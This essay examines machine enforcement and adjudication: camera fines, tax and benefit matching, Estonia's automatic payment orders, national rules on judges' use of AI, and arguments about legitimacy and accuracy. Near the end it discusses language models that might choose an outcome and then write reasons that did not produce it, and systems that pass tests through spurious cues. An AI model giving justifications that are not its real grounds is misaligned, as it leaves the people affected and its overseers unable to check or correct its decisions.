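# Delegating law enforcement and judicial decisions to machines

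## What does it mean to let a machine enforce or judge?

When a public authority delegates a decision to a machine, the machine's output takes effect as the decision, though in some cases a person can step in first. The decision may be a fine, a demand to repay a welfare benefit, or a ruling on whether one neighbour owes another money. Delegation goes further than storing case files and searching the law, which authorities have used computers to do for decades. Lawyers, philosophers and economists disagree about which decisions a machine should be allowed to make, and much of the disagreement comes from grouping together tasks that have little in common.

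### Enforcement and adjudication

Enforcement means detecting a breach of the law and applying the consequence. A speed camera is an everyday example. A sensor records a car at 62 km/h where the limit is 50, the camera photographs the number plate, software finds the registered owner in a vehicle database, and the owner receives a letter with a fixed fine. The state acts on its own initiative, before any dispute has arisen, and sets the fine from the measured speed and a table of penalties.

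Adjudication means deciding a dispute or a charge by finding the facts and applying the law to them. For example, a tenant might go to a small claims court to recover an £800 deposit. The landlord says the tenant ruined the carpet, and the tenant says the stain was there from the start. The judge has to hear both, decide whom to believe, read the lease, and rule on how much of the deposit the landlord must repay. The American law professor Anthony D'Amato (1977) wrote in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, an early proposal for computer judges, that typical small claims "turn on disputed facts, not on complicated legal questions". The machine he imagined would supply only the law, after a jury or some other fact-finder had established what happened and someone had typed in the findings.

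A single case can pass from enforcement to adjudication. If a driver responds to a fine by saying she had sold the car a week earlier, someone must adjudicate the dispute. The same happens when a benefits agency stops a payment and the recipient complains to a tribunal. The distinction matters because arguments about one activity often don't apply to the other. Good evidence that a camera measures speed accurately, for example, is not evidence that a program can tell whether a carpet was already stained.

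### How much the machine decides

In the mildest arrangement, the machine advises. Some American courts receive a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or reoffend, and the judge decides about bail. Judges often override such scores. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on them and concludes that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

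When a machine drafts, it writes the text of the judgment or penalty notice, and an official reads it, makes any necessary changes and signs it. One step further, the machine decides unless someone objects, which is roughly how a camera fine works if the driver pays. At the far end of the scale, the machine's decision is final, and no person has the power to change it. Research on joint decision-making also describes an arrangement that does not fit this scale well. In the version that *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes, a person and a machine work as peers. Each gives an answer, and a fixed procedure determines the decision from both, for example by taking the more confident answer.

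Using a machine for advice or drafting is not strictly delegation, because an official must still adopt the output before it binds anyone. In practice the distinction is less clear. An official who signs forty drafts an hour has effectively delegated the decisions, and a person who doesn't object to a decision may have accepted it or may never have understood the letter about it.

### Two routes to a legal outcome

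Law lends itself to automation partly because much of it already consists of if-then rules. In the summary of *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021), if factors A, B and C are present, then response Z should follow. Software can get from A, B and C to Z in two quite different ways, and an invented heating grant illustrates both. A household receives £300 a year if its monthly income is below £1,500 and its savings are no more than £10,000. If a member is over 75, savings do not count. A 78-year-old woman who lives alone on £1,400 a month and has £12,000 in savings applies for the grant.

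In a rule-based system, people write the legal rule into the software as explicit instructions. Somebody breaks the text into conditions and joins them up:

*eligible = (income < 1,500) and (savings ≤ 10,000 or oldest member > 75)*

The program then checks the applicant's data against each condition. She meets the income condition. She fails the savings condition but meets the age condition on the other side of the "or", so the whole expression is true, and another line sets the amount at £300. Anyone who can read the expression can see why she got the money, and the next applicant with the same figures will get the same result.

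Real statutes can be written as such rules up to a point. In 1986 researchers turned the British Nationality Act into about 150 of them. One rule, as Denvir, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) describe it in *The Devil in the Detail*, makes a child a British citizen if the child was born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force and at least one parent was then a citizen or settled in the country. Some governments now want to publish such code alongside the law, an approach called Rules as Code. The OECD, quoted in the Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, defines it as an official version of the rules in a form that computers can process.

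Some legal terms need interpretation before a program can apply them. "Income", for example, may or may not include a monthly gift from a daughter. If the programmer decides this in advance, one reading of the law gains an authority it may not deserve. If the program leaves the question to the user, it maps the legal reasoning without performing it, as Denvir and colleagues point out. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports the view of Australian commentators that only prescriptive rules are easy to code, while provisions that call for judgement need a human decision-maker.

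A learned system, by contrast, gets its behaviour from data, so nobody needs to write down the heating rule. The developers collect, say, 50,000 past applications, with each applicant's income, savings and age, and the outcome. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it, training means fitting many versions of a function to those records and keeping the one with the smallest prediction error. For the woman of 78, the function returns a probability, perhaps 0.62, that a case like hers ends in a grant. Someone still has to choose the threshold for a yes. She would get the money if it were 0.5, but not if it were 0.7. A lower threshold means paying more people who do not qualify but turning away fewer who do. Deciding which mistake is worse requires a value judgment that cannot be derived from the data.

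The system also learns whatever the officials did, including their mistakes. If they overlooked the exception for over-75s in half of the old cases, the model will count being 78 in a person's favour only some of the time.

Language models such as those behind chatbots are also learned systems, but they can read the rule along with the application and write an answer with reasons. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested them on rules with the same "unless, unless" structure as the heating grant. In March 2026 one leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The researchers reran each of the seven failed cases ten times and never got a correct answer. By April most of those errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. The scores deserve little weight now, because all three researchers work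 for a company that makes a competing rule-based engine and the models tested date from early 2026. The change between March and April is more interesting, because the answer to an identical case changed within weeks under the same law, and a user would have had no notice of it.

In the hybrid approach of *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), a language model translates the statute and the facts of the case into code, and a conventional logic program computes the result. This makes the calculation dependable and shifts the risk of error to the translation. If every case uses the same translation of the statute, an error in it will affect everyone to whom the mistranslated provision applies.

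### Appeals, precedents and the two senses of legitimacy

Suppose an official, or the agency's software, refuses the woman her grant. This refusal is the first-instance decision, the first ruling on her case that has legal effect. She can ask a tribunal, which is usually less formal than a court and independent of the agency, to review it. Lawyers often distinguish this review from an appeal in the strict sense, which goes from a lower court to a higher one. The difference doesn't matter for most purposes here, so "appeal" will mean any request that a higher or separate body reverse a decision.

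An appeal can matter to people other than the one who brings it. If the court above the tribunal rules that savings set aside for a funeral do not count, its ruling may become a precedent, a past ruling that later decision-makers must follow or usually do. Denvir and colleagues set out the simple structure of reasoning from precedent: one case resembles another, a proposition held in the earlier case, so it holds in the later one. The difficulty lies in deciding whether the cases resemble each other, for example whether money for a grandchild's wedding is like money for a funeral.

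Whether people ought to accept any of these decisions is a question of legitimacy, a word with two senses that writers on automation do not always distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive sense to the sociologist Max Weber, who considered a regime legitimate if its members believed in its authority. Applied to courts and agencies, this is perceived legitimacy, or whether people believe that a decision-maker is fair and entitled to decide. Normative legitimacy concerns whether the decision-maker has the right to decide and whether its decisions deserve respect, though philosophers disagree about what confers that right. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy but cannot establish normative legitimacy, because people may trust an authority that has no right to rule them or distrust one that does.

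Legitimacy is also different from correctness. John Rawls held that an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. Something similar is true of single rulings, since a court may get the deposit case wrong and still have had the right to decide it.

### An old idea

The hope of taking the human element out of judging is much older than the computer. In his writings on law from the 1660s, Leibniz wanted to turn legal argument into computation, as Pagallo and Durante recount in *The Pros and Cons of Legal Automation and its Governance*. He imagined disputants picking up their pencils and saying "Let us calculate". Jeremy Bentham wanted to replace judge-made law, which he attacked as vague, with written codes. In 1958, two years after artificial intelligence became a named field, a conference paper by Mehl proposed using logic to search the law and draw inferences from it. By 1977 a program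 called TAXMAN could apply part of the American tax code to corporate reorganisations.

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, had written a program that imitated a psychotherapist and was appalled that real psychiatrists took it seriously. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), he granted that computers "can make judicial decisions" but argued that nobody should give them the task, because they would decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He objected even though he saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer might become, a point he repeated in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). He argued that because a computer does not grow up among people as people do, its intelligence would always remain alien in some human affairs.

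D'Amato replied the next year with a cost-benefit analysis. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that the law gives a determinate answer to every case. Researchers would enter the facts and the winner of every reported case, and a statistical regression would place each new case on a scale running from the defendant's side to the plaintiff's. A score of 0.476 means that the plaintiff wins, and a score of −0.77 means that the defendant does. Any case scoring between −0.05 and 0.05 could go to a higher court, whose ruling would then be added to the program. Today this would be called a learned system, whereas TAXMAN was rule-based. D'Amato wanted to begin with preliminary questions, such as which court should hear a case or which state's law governs it, because the side with the weaker case has an incentive to argue about these until the other side runs out of money. He acknowledged that the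 system would cause "a freezing of the precedents", and expected legislatures and the highest court to make the changes that judges no longer would.

### The case for delegation

D'Amato's article already contains most of what advocates say today. Machines are fast and, once built, cheap to run. That matters most to people with small claims, for whom a slow or expensive decision may be useless. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* adds that a government could in theory use what it saves on administering welfare to pay for more generous benefits. Predictability also saves money, because two sides that can enter the same facts and see the same result have less reason to go to court.

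One argument for letting machines judge is that they would be more consistent than human judges, whose record can be alarming. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Robert Buckland, a former British justice secretary, cites a study of American asylum cases in which one judge granted protection to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences between the applicants would have to be enormous to explain that gap. Applying a single program to all of them would close it. But consistency is worth having only if the common standard is decent, since a program that refused everybody would also close the gap.

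Freedom from bias is the most contested item. D'Amato expected computers to have no bias unless somebody programmed it in. That is plausible for rules that people write out and can inspect, but a system that learns from data can also pick up bias from the data. Buckland gives the example of a model trained on past asylum rulings by judges prejudiced against applicants from Chad, which would learn the prejudice and keep applying it.

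Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a notation for predictions about defendants that also suits other judgements. The machine's prediction is *f(X)*, where *X* stands for the recorded facts. The judge's is *g(X, U, ε)*, where *U* is relevant information that never reaches the file, such as signs of remorse, and *ε* is noise, such as the judge's fatigue. Delegating the decision removes both *U* and *ε*. Advocates emphasise the noise that is removed, while sceptics emphasise the information that is lost, so the case for delegation depends on how much of each a type of case contains. A speeding fine has little of either once the camera has taken its reading, while the quarrel over the carpet may have a great deal of both.

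D'Amato himself thought criminal trials were the worst place to begin, because a computer that must follow the law could not acquit a legally guilty defendant, as an American jury can.

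## Where do machines already enforce or decide, and what do the rules allow?

By late 2026, machines were enforcing much routine law, while judges in most countries still decided cases themselves, at least formally. Estonia has a court procedure in which a computer produces binding orders, but the Estonian "robot judge", the best-known supposed exception, never existed.

### Fines, taxes and benefits

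Speed cameras work in much the same way everywhere, but countries differ in what happens after one catches a speeding car. In Britain, the police first write to the registered keeper to ask who was driving. The driver is then offered a fixed penalty, and can turn it down and have a magistrates' court decide. In the Netherlands, the keeper is fined directly for most minor speeding and has to appeal to have the fine cancelled. The Dutch procedure is closer to full delegation, because the penalty takes effect unless the keeper acts.

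Tax authorities do something similar with records. Software compares each person's tax return with what employers and banks report having paid them. If a bank has reported $400 in interest and the return shows none, the US Internal Revenue Service can send a letter, called a CP2000 notice, to propose a higher tax bill and ask whether the taxpayer agrees. If the taxpayer doesn't reply, the agency sends a formal notice of deficiency. Unless the taxpayer goes to the Tax Court within 90 days, the proposed amount becomes a debt.

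Welfare agencies compare benefit payments with wage and tax records. These records can differ without anyone having broken a rule. For instance, a casual worker's annual wages do not show in which fortnights the money was earned. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts calculated on the assumption that it was earned evenly across the year.

Some police forces want cameras to detect far more than speeding. In 2025 the head of Estonia's police spoke of linking the whole network of public cameras to AI that would detect violations and respond before anything serious happened, according to *Estonia* (2026), the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's survey of AI in the country's justice system. By March 2026 the police had published no concrete plan. In 2017 and 2018 they ran security cameras with facial recognition and watchlists of suspects, but the cameras did not lead them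 to anyone on the lists. The technology has improved a great deal since then.

### The Estonian robot judge

In March 2019, Wired magazine reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for small claims. Articles such as the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) quickly spread the story. According to these reports, an AI would read the documents and decide the case, and a human judge could revise the result.

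In the Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), an official called the Wired article misleading and wrote that there had been no such project "or even an ambition" in the Estonian public sector. The ministry did have a more modest plan to automate the order for payment, a procedure for creditors who expect no dispute. The creditor claims a sum, the court notifies the debtor, and if the debtor does not object, the court orders payment without a hearing. A single department of one courthouse handled these claims, which made up about half of all Estonian civil cases in 2022. The department's software already generated and sent the documents, and nobody had to sign them.

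According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, by March 2026 a computer was automatically issuing payment orders for claims of up to €8,000, using information from the parties. Creditors can enforce these orders like judgments. Staff still check that the court has jurisdiction and that the papers reach the debtor. The parties learn from the official description that the procedure is fast, but not that a computer makes the initial decision.

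Estonia has therefore delegated a large class of court decisions that require very little judging. Nobody in the payment department has to decide whom to believe, because a claim leaves the procedure if the debtor disputes it. Villu Kõve, the country's chief justice, described a similar boundary in 2020. He thought AI might one day handle some standard matters entirely, with people involved only in disputes and appeals.

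### Courts in Brazil, China and the United States

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of the three countries, reports that Brazil had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023 and that its judges each issued an average of 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than an hour per ruling, before any time spent on procedural orders. This workload gives judges a reason to want help. Many began using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on their own subscriptions to summarise files, transcribe hearings and compare witness statements, while some courts built their own systems.

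In March 2025 Brazil's National Council of Justice, which regulates the courts, issued binding rules on their use of AI. A person must review any AI-generated text before it goes into a judgment. A judge may use a tool to help with drafting but may not ask it how to decide the case, and the judge remains responsible for the ruling. Courts must also enter every AI tool in a national register. Ferrari, a federal judge, helped to write these rules, so the article's favourable view of them comes partly from an insider.

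In China, a national system called Same Type Case Reference finds earlier cases that resemble the new one and drafts judgments, and some regions offer what Ferrari and colleagues call "robojudges". But in a December 2022 opinion, the Supreme People's Court said that AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes, and that the judge remains responsible for the decision.

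The United States has no national programme. Individual courts run their own pilots, and few have custom-built systems. Ferrari and colleagues attribute this to decentralised court governance, bad early experiences with risk scores, and lawyers citing AI-invented cases in court filings. The judge signs the ruling, as in Brazil and China, but American judges may consult predictions that Brazilian judges may not. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed a risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. Brazil's council, which had followed the debate over that case, prohibited using AI to predict reoffending from a person's personality traits or behavioural profile.

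### When a judge may have relied on AI

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in a Nevada family case, sued the state judge, Mari Parlade, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI and so had not performed a judicial act. A federal judge dismissed the claim on 12 August 2026, Yona recounts in *No Can Sue*. According to the ruling, which the law professor Eugene Volokh quotes at length in Reason, immunity depends on the kind of act, not on who or what did the thinking. Issuing a decision is a normal judicial function, so the judge is immune even if the allegation is true.

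The court never tested the allegation, and there are reasons not to assume it is true. In its *Order to Show Cause*, the US District Court for the District of Nevada had already asked Phillips to explain why it should not declare him a vexatious litigant. The dismissal still allows other challenges. Volokh points out that a party can raise the use of AI on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings against the judge.

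*FJL v TGO* (2026), an appeal in the High Court of South Africa, involved a divorced father who wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge had ordered that they stay at the private school while the father sought a further appeal. The judgment contained eleven faulty references, including one to a nonexistent case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*. On 31 July three judges upheld the order. Two of them thought the order correct and declined to discuss AI.

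The third judge, Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She considered AI the most plausible explanation for the invented case but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of the constitutional right to have a court decide one's dispute. She then set the faulty authorities aside, applied the real ones to the facts and reached the same order. Her remarks on AI do not bind later courts, because the majority did not join them, but the South African lawyer Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, calls them the leading judicial discussion of the subject in the common law world.

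India's Supreme Court had been much stricter four weeks earlier. In a bankruptcy case that Opperman quotes, it held that a ruling resting on precedents invented by AI is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not those precedents affected the outcome. It set the ruling aside and sent the case back. This approach gives judges a strong reason to check their sources, but the parties pay for a second hearing even if the mistake was not theirs. In the South African case, the same approach would have reopened the question of the children's school mid-year.

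Canadian courts have an older test that might apply to judgments written with AI. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, describes a trial judge who copied long passages from one side's written argument. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying alone does not undo a judgment. A challenger has to show that a reasonable person would conclude the judge had not considered the issues independently. Lee, a Canadian lawyer, thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test. That seems too sweeping, since a judge can think a case through and then use AI to write it up.

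### New rules for judges

Québec's courts acted after the newspaper La Presse reported in March 2026 that a judgment in a commercial fraud case cited rulings that did not exist. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* reports that more than $120 million was at stake and that the defendants have appealed. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI.

On 31 August, Québec's four levels of court jointly published *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, guidelines on judges' use of generative AI. Judges should not use generative AI if the purpose or effect is to determine the outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or their relevance, or formulate the reasons. They may use it to correct or translate text they have written themselves, but not to draft judgments. They may also ask for a chronology of facts they have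 already identified, or for a purely descriptive summary of a document. They must check everything against the source and cannot blame the tool for an error. The chief judges present the guidelines as recommendations, despite the firm language.

India's proposed rules would have more force if adopted. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) came out as a draft on 3 June, with comments open until 15 July. In late November the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described them as a draft. Under regulation 4, AI could only assist, and only judges could determine law, fact and justice. Regulation 20, as quoted in The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026), would forbid any judicial outcome reached "through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone".

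The draft still has a gap. Regulation 8 requires officers to take reasonable care to verify what an AI system produces, but lets the responsible officer skip the check for reasons recorded in writing. An overworked court could come to treat its workload as such a reason.

### The European Union

Rules written for judges do not cover camera fines or tax letters. In the European Union, many of these decisions fall under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable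 safeguards.

The last exception, for automation authorised by law, matters most for public authorities because a parliament can use it to permit automatic tax assessments or payment orders. Legislators choose the safeguards in these cases, whereas the GDPR guarantees people affected by automation based on contract or consent at least the chance to get a person involved, state their view and contest the decision. A separate directive sets a similar ban for police and prosecutors dealing with crime, and a national law that permits automation under it must at least give people a right to human intervention.

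Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An organisation therefore cannot always avoid Article 22 by having an employee pass on the machine's output.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and include predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. High-risk systems include those that help courts interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts, and those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Under the Act as passed, these duties start on 2 August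 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, applies regardless of that timetable.

The Act's preamble also states that final decision-making in court must remain human, but a preamble only guides interpretation and does not create a ban by itself. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A rule-based program that calculates fines would therefore usually fall outside the AI Act, although Article 22 could still apply to it.

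### Between help and decision

Opperman surveyed guidance from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States and found that it consistently allows judges to use AI as an assistant, for summaries, research, editing and perhaps drafting, but not to make decisions. Brazil, Québec and the Indian draft follow the same principle but differ on how much help they allow. Brazil lets judges use AI to help draft judgments, while Québec says judges should not even run a draft judgment through a language tool.

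This line is hard to maintain when a tool summarizes evidence. Suppose the judge in the dispute over the tenant's deposit asks for a one-page summary of 300 messages between tenant and landlord. The tool leaves out a message from the first week in which the landlord mentions a mark on the carpet. The Québec courts try to deal with this by separating descriptive selection, which reports who said what and in which order, from normative selection, which determines what is relevant or credible. But a one-page summary has to leave things out, and choosing what to omit involves some view of what matters. The remedy in the courts' guidelines is to check the summary against the source, though the courts concede that checking may use up the time saved.

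The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a trial in which 22 volunteer judges had nine specialised assistants for 98 days. None of the assistants could draft judgments or interpret the law. The writing assistant accounted for 479 of the 893 sessions, which suggests that judges did not mainly want help with research. No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision, but this is weak evidence because the judges were volunteers reporting on themselves, and people do not always notice when a first suggestion has steered them. The court also acknowledged that several judges had been using such tools privately before the trial, with no oversight.

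Private arbitrators face the same problem. The American Arbitration Association already offers an AI arbitrator that drafts awards for a person to finalise. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Québec annulled an arbitrator's award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). Milo cites reports that the court concluded from the award's invented authorities that the arbitrator had effectively delegated the decision.

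People suspected AI use in Québec and South Africa because someone looked up a citation and could not find the source. Lee notes that Québec's judges do not have to disclose their use of AI, so a losing party has few other ways to find out. A tool that cited only real cases would remove even that clue, whether the judge had used it to correct grammar or to decide the case.

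## Can a decision bind people if no person made it?

Suppose a tenant sues for her £800 deposit, and a court's software decides the case without a judge reading the file. No one can find a mistake in the decision, which describes the evidence fairly, cites only real cases and reaches the result most judges would have reached. It binds her legally if the law gives it that effect, as Estonian law does for automatic payment orders. The question of normative legitimacy is whether the law should give it that effect, and whether she would owe it the respect people ordinarily owe a court's decision.

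### Judging a judge by the results

One answer is that only results matter. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, defends it with an argument that comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Society needs judges for what they produce, which is sound decisions backed by good reasons.
2. If a machine's opinions persuade experts at least as often as an average judge's do, its decisions and reasons are at least as good.
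3. Society should therefore accept such a machine as a judge, provided it is secure against hacking.

Volokh proposes a contest to find out whether a machine is that persuasive. The program and, say, ten judges of ordinary ability write opinions in the same ten cases. Ten experts, perhaps retired judges, read the opinions without knowing who wrote which. He calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The machine only has to match the average of the judges it would replace. A program meant for a supreme court would compete against experienced appeal judges, while one meant for small claims would compete against the people who hear those cases.

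Volokh chose persuasion as the test because experts disagree about which answers are correct, especially where the law uses a vague standard such as "reasonable". A reader persuaded by an opinion believes the result is right, whatever theory of law the reader holds. In the deposit case, a machine could write the best opinion it can for awarding £800, another for £300 and another for nothing, score each for persuasiveness, and issue the one that scores highest.

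The second premise is the weak one. An opinion can persuade by leaving out evidence, such as the message in which the landlord mentions an old stain. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled persuaders, but in court they had opposing lawyers to point out omissions. The panel would need the whole file and both sides' arguments, and even then a machine's opinion could win by appealing to prejudices the panel shares. Volokh accepts that evaluators have biases but points out that the people who choose human judges do too.

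Persuasiveness is a poor guide to the facts of a case, so Volokh proposes a separate test for fact-finding. The machine and several judges watch the same recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth, for example because conclusive evidence turned up later. Whoever finds the truth more often does better, regardless of how well they write.

Under Volokh's proposal, a program that passed would begin by drafting opinions for judges. If they almost never had to change its drafts, he would promote it, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner and stops checking every piece of work. He would try machine judges first in arbitration between businesses that agree to it, and he thinks using them in American courts would generally require a constitutional amendment. Arbitration is a good way to measure a machine's competence but a weaker test of its legitimacy, because an arbitrator's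 authority comes from the parties' consent, which a criminal defendant has not given.

### Three ways to prove accuracy

A decision can persuade a panel and still be wrong. People might accept a machine judge that is more accurate than a human one, even if they would reject one that is cheaper but worse. In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) therefore looked for ways to show that a machine is more accurate, which he calls the consensus, comparison and process paths.

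On the consensus path, everyone involved agrees that the machine is better. Hasday's example is the radar system that calls balls and strikes in the top minor league of American baseball. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, and even people who oppose the system concede that it is more accurate.

To work out when such agreement is possible, Hasday separates determinate cases, on which all judges would agree after a full review of the evidence, from indeterminate ones, on which they would still disagree about the law or the facts. Suppose that of every 100 cases, *A* are determinate and *B* are not. Human judges get a share *C* of the determinate cases wrong, and the machine gets a share *D* wrong. The machine then avoids *A × (C − D)* errors in the determinate cases. At worst, it is wrong in all *B* of the other cases and the humans are right in all of them. It still comes out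 ahead if

*A × (C − D) > B*

In Hasday's illustration, 95 of every 100 pitches are determinate, umpires miss 8% of those, and the machine misses none. The machine therefore avoids 7.6 errors and can do worse than umpires on at most the other 5 pitches, so even a sceptic has to admit it is better.

Courts hear a different mix of cases, because clear ones often settle or never reach a judge. If 40 of every 100 cases in a court were indeterminate, even a perfect machine could pass only if the judges got more than two thirds of the easy cases wrong. Hasday thinks the conditions may be better where lawyers do not select the cases, as with asylum claims, foreclosures and patent applications. Parking fines, which he does not discuss, seem even more similar to pitches.

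Even where people disagree, they can compare the machine with judges on a chosen measure. Hasday cites a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants. Such estimates are difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Most areas of law also have no similar outcome to count.

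Hasday himself finds the method hard to apply, even to bail. He suggests comparing how well machines and lower judges each match the rulings of the appeal judges who review the lower judges' decisions. This would work in many more areas of law. But it treats the appeal court's answer as correct, and appeal courts see only cases that somebody chose to appeal.

The process path depends on showing that the machine decides reliably. Hasday draws on the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If several judges decide independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. With three judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine, it is right about 90% of the time. A machine that could reliably reproduce the majority view of qualified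 judges would give every small claim the benefit of a large panel. But judges who attended the same law schools and read the same precedents may not be independent. They may share a mistake, and a machine that copies the majority will copy that mistake too.

All of these methods require someone to decide what counts as right. Baseball's rulebook defines the strike zone as a three-dimensional space, but a machine applying that definition called some pitches strikes that players and fans regarded as balls. The league switched the machine to a flat zone that departs from the rulebook. The machine could measure either zone, but people had to choose which one it used. A legal system faces a similar choice whenever a statute's wording conflicts with its purpose.

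### Plato's two doctors

Hasday argues that some familiar objections lose their force once people accept that a machine is accurate. People who are confident that a decision is correct have less need to know how the machine reached it. The philosopher John Tasioulas disagrees in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*. He tests machine judges against the standard they seem best able to meet, the rule of law in a narrow sense, which requires authorities to publish clear and stable rules and decide cases by them.

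He argues that officials should apply the published law because this respects people's ability to reason about what to do and to plan around the rules. In his view, a decision shows that respect fully only if whoever made it followed the law because it was the law, can explain the decision and can take responsibility for it. He argues that machines cannot meet all of these conditions, so their decisions lack part of what makes the rule of law valuable, even when the result is exactly what the law requires.

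Tasioulas takes his central image from Plato's *Laws*. Slave doctors hurry from one sick slave to the next, prescribe by trial and error, and explain nothing. The free doctor studies the illness, talks to the patient and their friends, and prescribes only with the patient's consent. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor to a machine trained on a large amount of past data.

Many patients would put up with the slave doctor's manner if he cured more people, and it is hard to call them unreasonable. Tasioulas can accept this, because he claims only that the free doctor's way of working has value of its own, which better results may outweigh. To show that process can matter, he gives the example of choosing a life partner. People have reason to make that choice themselves even if a wise parent would choose better. But a litigant does not choose the outcome under either a human or a machine judge,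 so the example is weaker evidence that process matters in court.

A more awkward reply is that many people have no access to a court at all. Tasioulas himself cites OECD research that only 46% of the world's population lives under the protection of the law. Even people who reach a court may get little attention from it. Hasday quotes Richard Posner, who had just retired from a US federal appeals court, on how it handled appeals by people without lawyers. Posner said that junior staff attorneys dealt with the papers and tended to be hostile because they sensed that the judges did not care about these appeals. Those appellants would get little attention from a judge whether staff attorneys or a machine handled their cases.

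Tasioulas answers that human judging at least makes a proper hearing possible, so people can hope for one. That hope is worth something where a government could realistically hire more judges, but much less to someone whose case has waited for years in a court that can't afford more.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Courts usually owe the losing party reasons, which let her see whether the judge considered her arguments and give her something to challenge on appeal. According to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court's authority to bind the parties also depends on reasons that a human judge has written and can defend. On this view, software may support a judge's decision but not replace it.

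A decision can bind people even if it comes without reasons. English and American juries, for example, convict people of murder without explaining their verdicts. Volokh notes that judges often rule in a single line. He expects that machines would have to write fuller reasons than judges do, because a machine has no record of personal integrity that could lead people to trust a decision without an explanation.

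Tasioulas sets four conditions beyond the existence of reasons for a decision. Someone must be able to explain the decision, and trade secrecy or the complexity of a machine-learning system can prevent this. Ordinary people must be able to follow the explanation. The explanation must legally justify the decision, not just describe what caused it. And that justification must be what actually produced the decision.

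He illustrates the difference between a cause and a justification with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by whether there was snow in the picture. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) raises a similar objection to software that accurately predicts how a good judge would rule, because its predictions would still come from correlations between features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts.

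Volokh would choose a machine judge by the quality of its opinions, however it produces them. He imagines two such judges, Hal, which applies programmed legal rules, and Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents. If the panel finds Robby's opinions more faithful to the law, he would appoint Robby. The risk is that a machine can do well on tests for the wrong reasons. The wolf program relies on snow in the background, so it will fail on a photograph of a husky on snow, and a test reveals this only if the testers thought to include such a picture. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to ask how a machine reaches them.

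Because a language model can write a readable legal justification for any result, the dispute shifts to whether those reasons produced the result or the model chose a winner first and wrote them afterwards. Volokh requires only that the reasons support the decision. He argues that human judges also construct explanations later, since people often can't tell why they believed one witness over another. Tasioulas calls a justification that played no part in the decision "fool's gold".

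Tasioulas is right that the difference matters, and one reason is practical. If the written reasons had no influence on the result, an appeal court that finds a flaw in them learns little about what went wrong, and the hidden factor that decided the case may decide the next one too.

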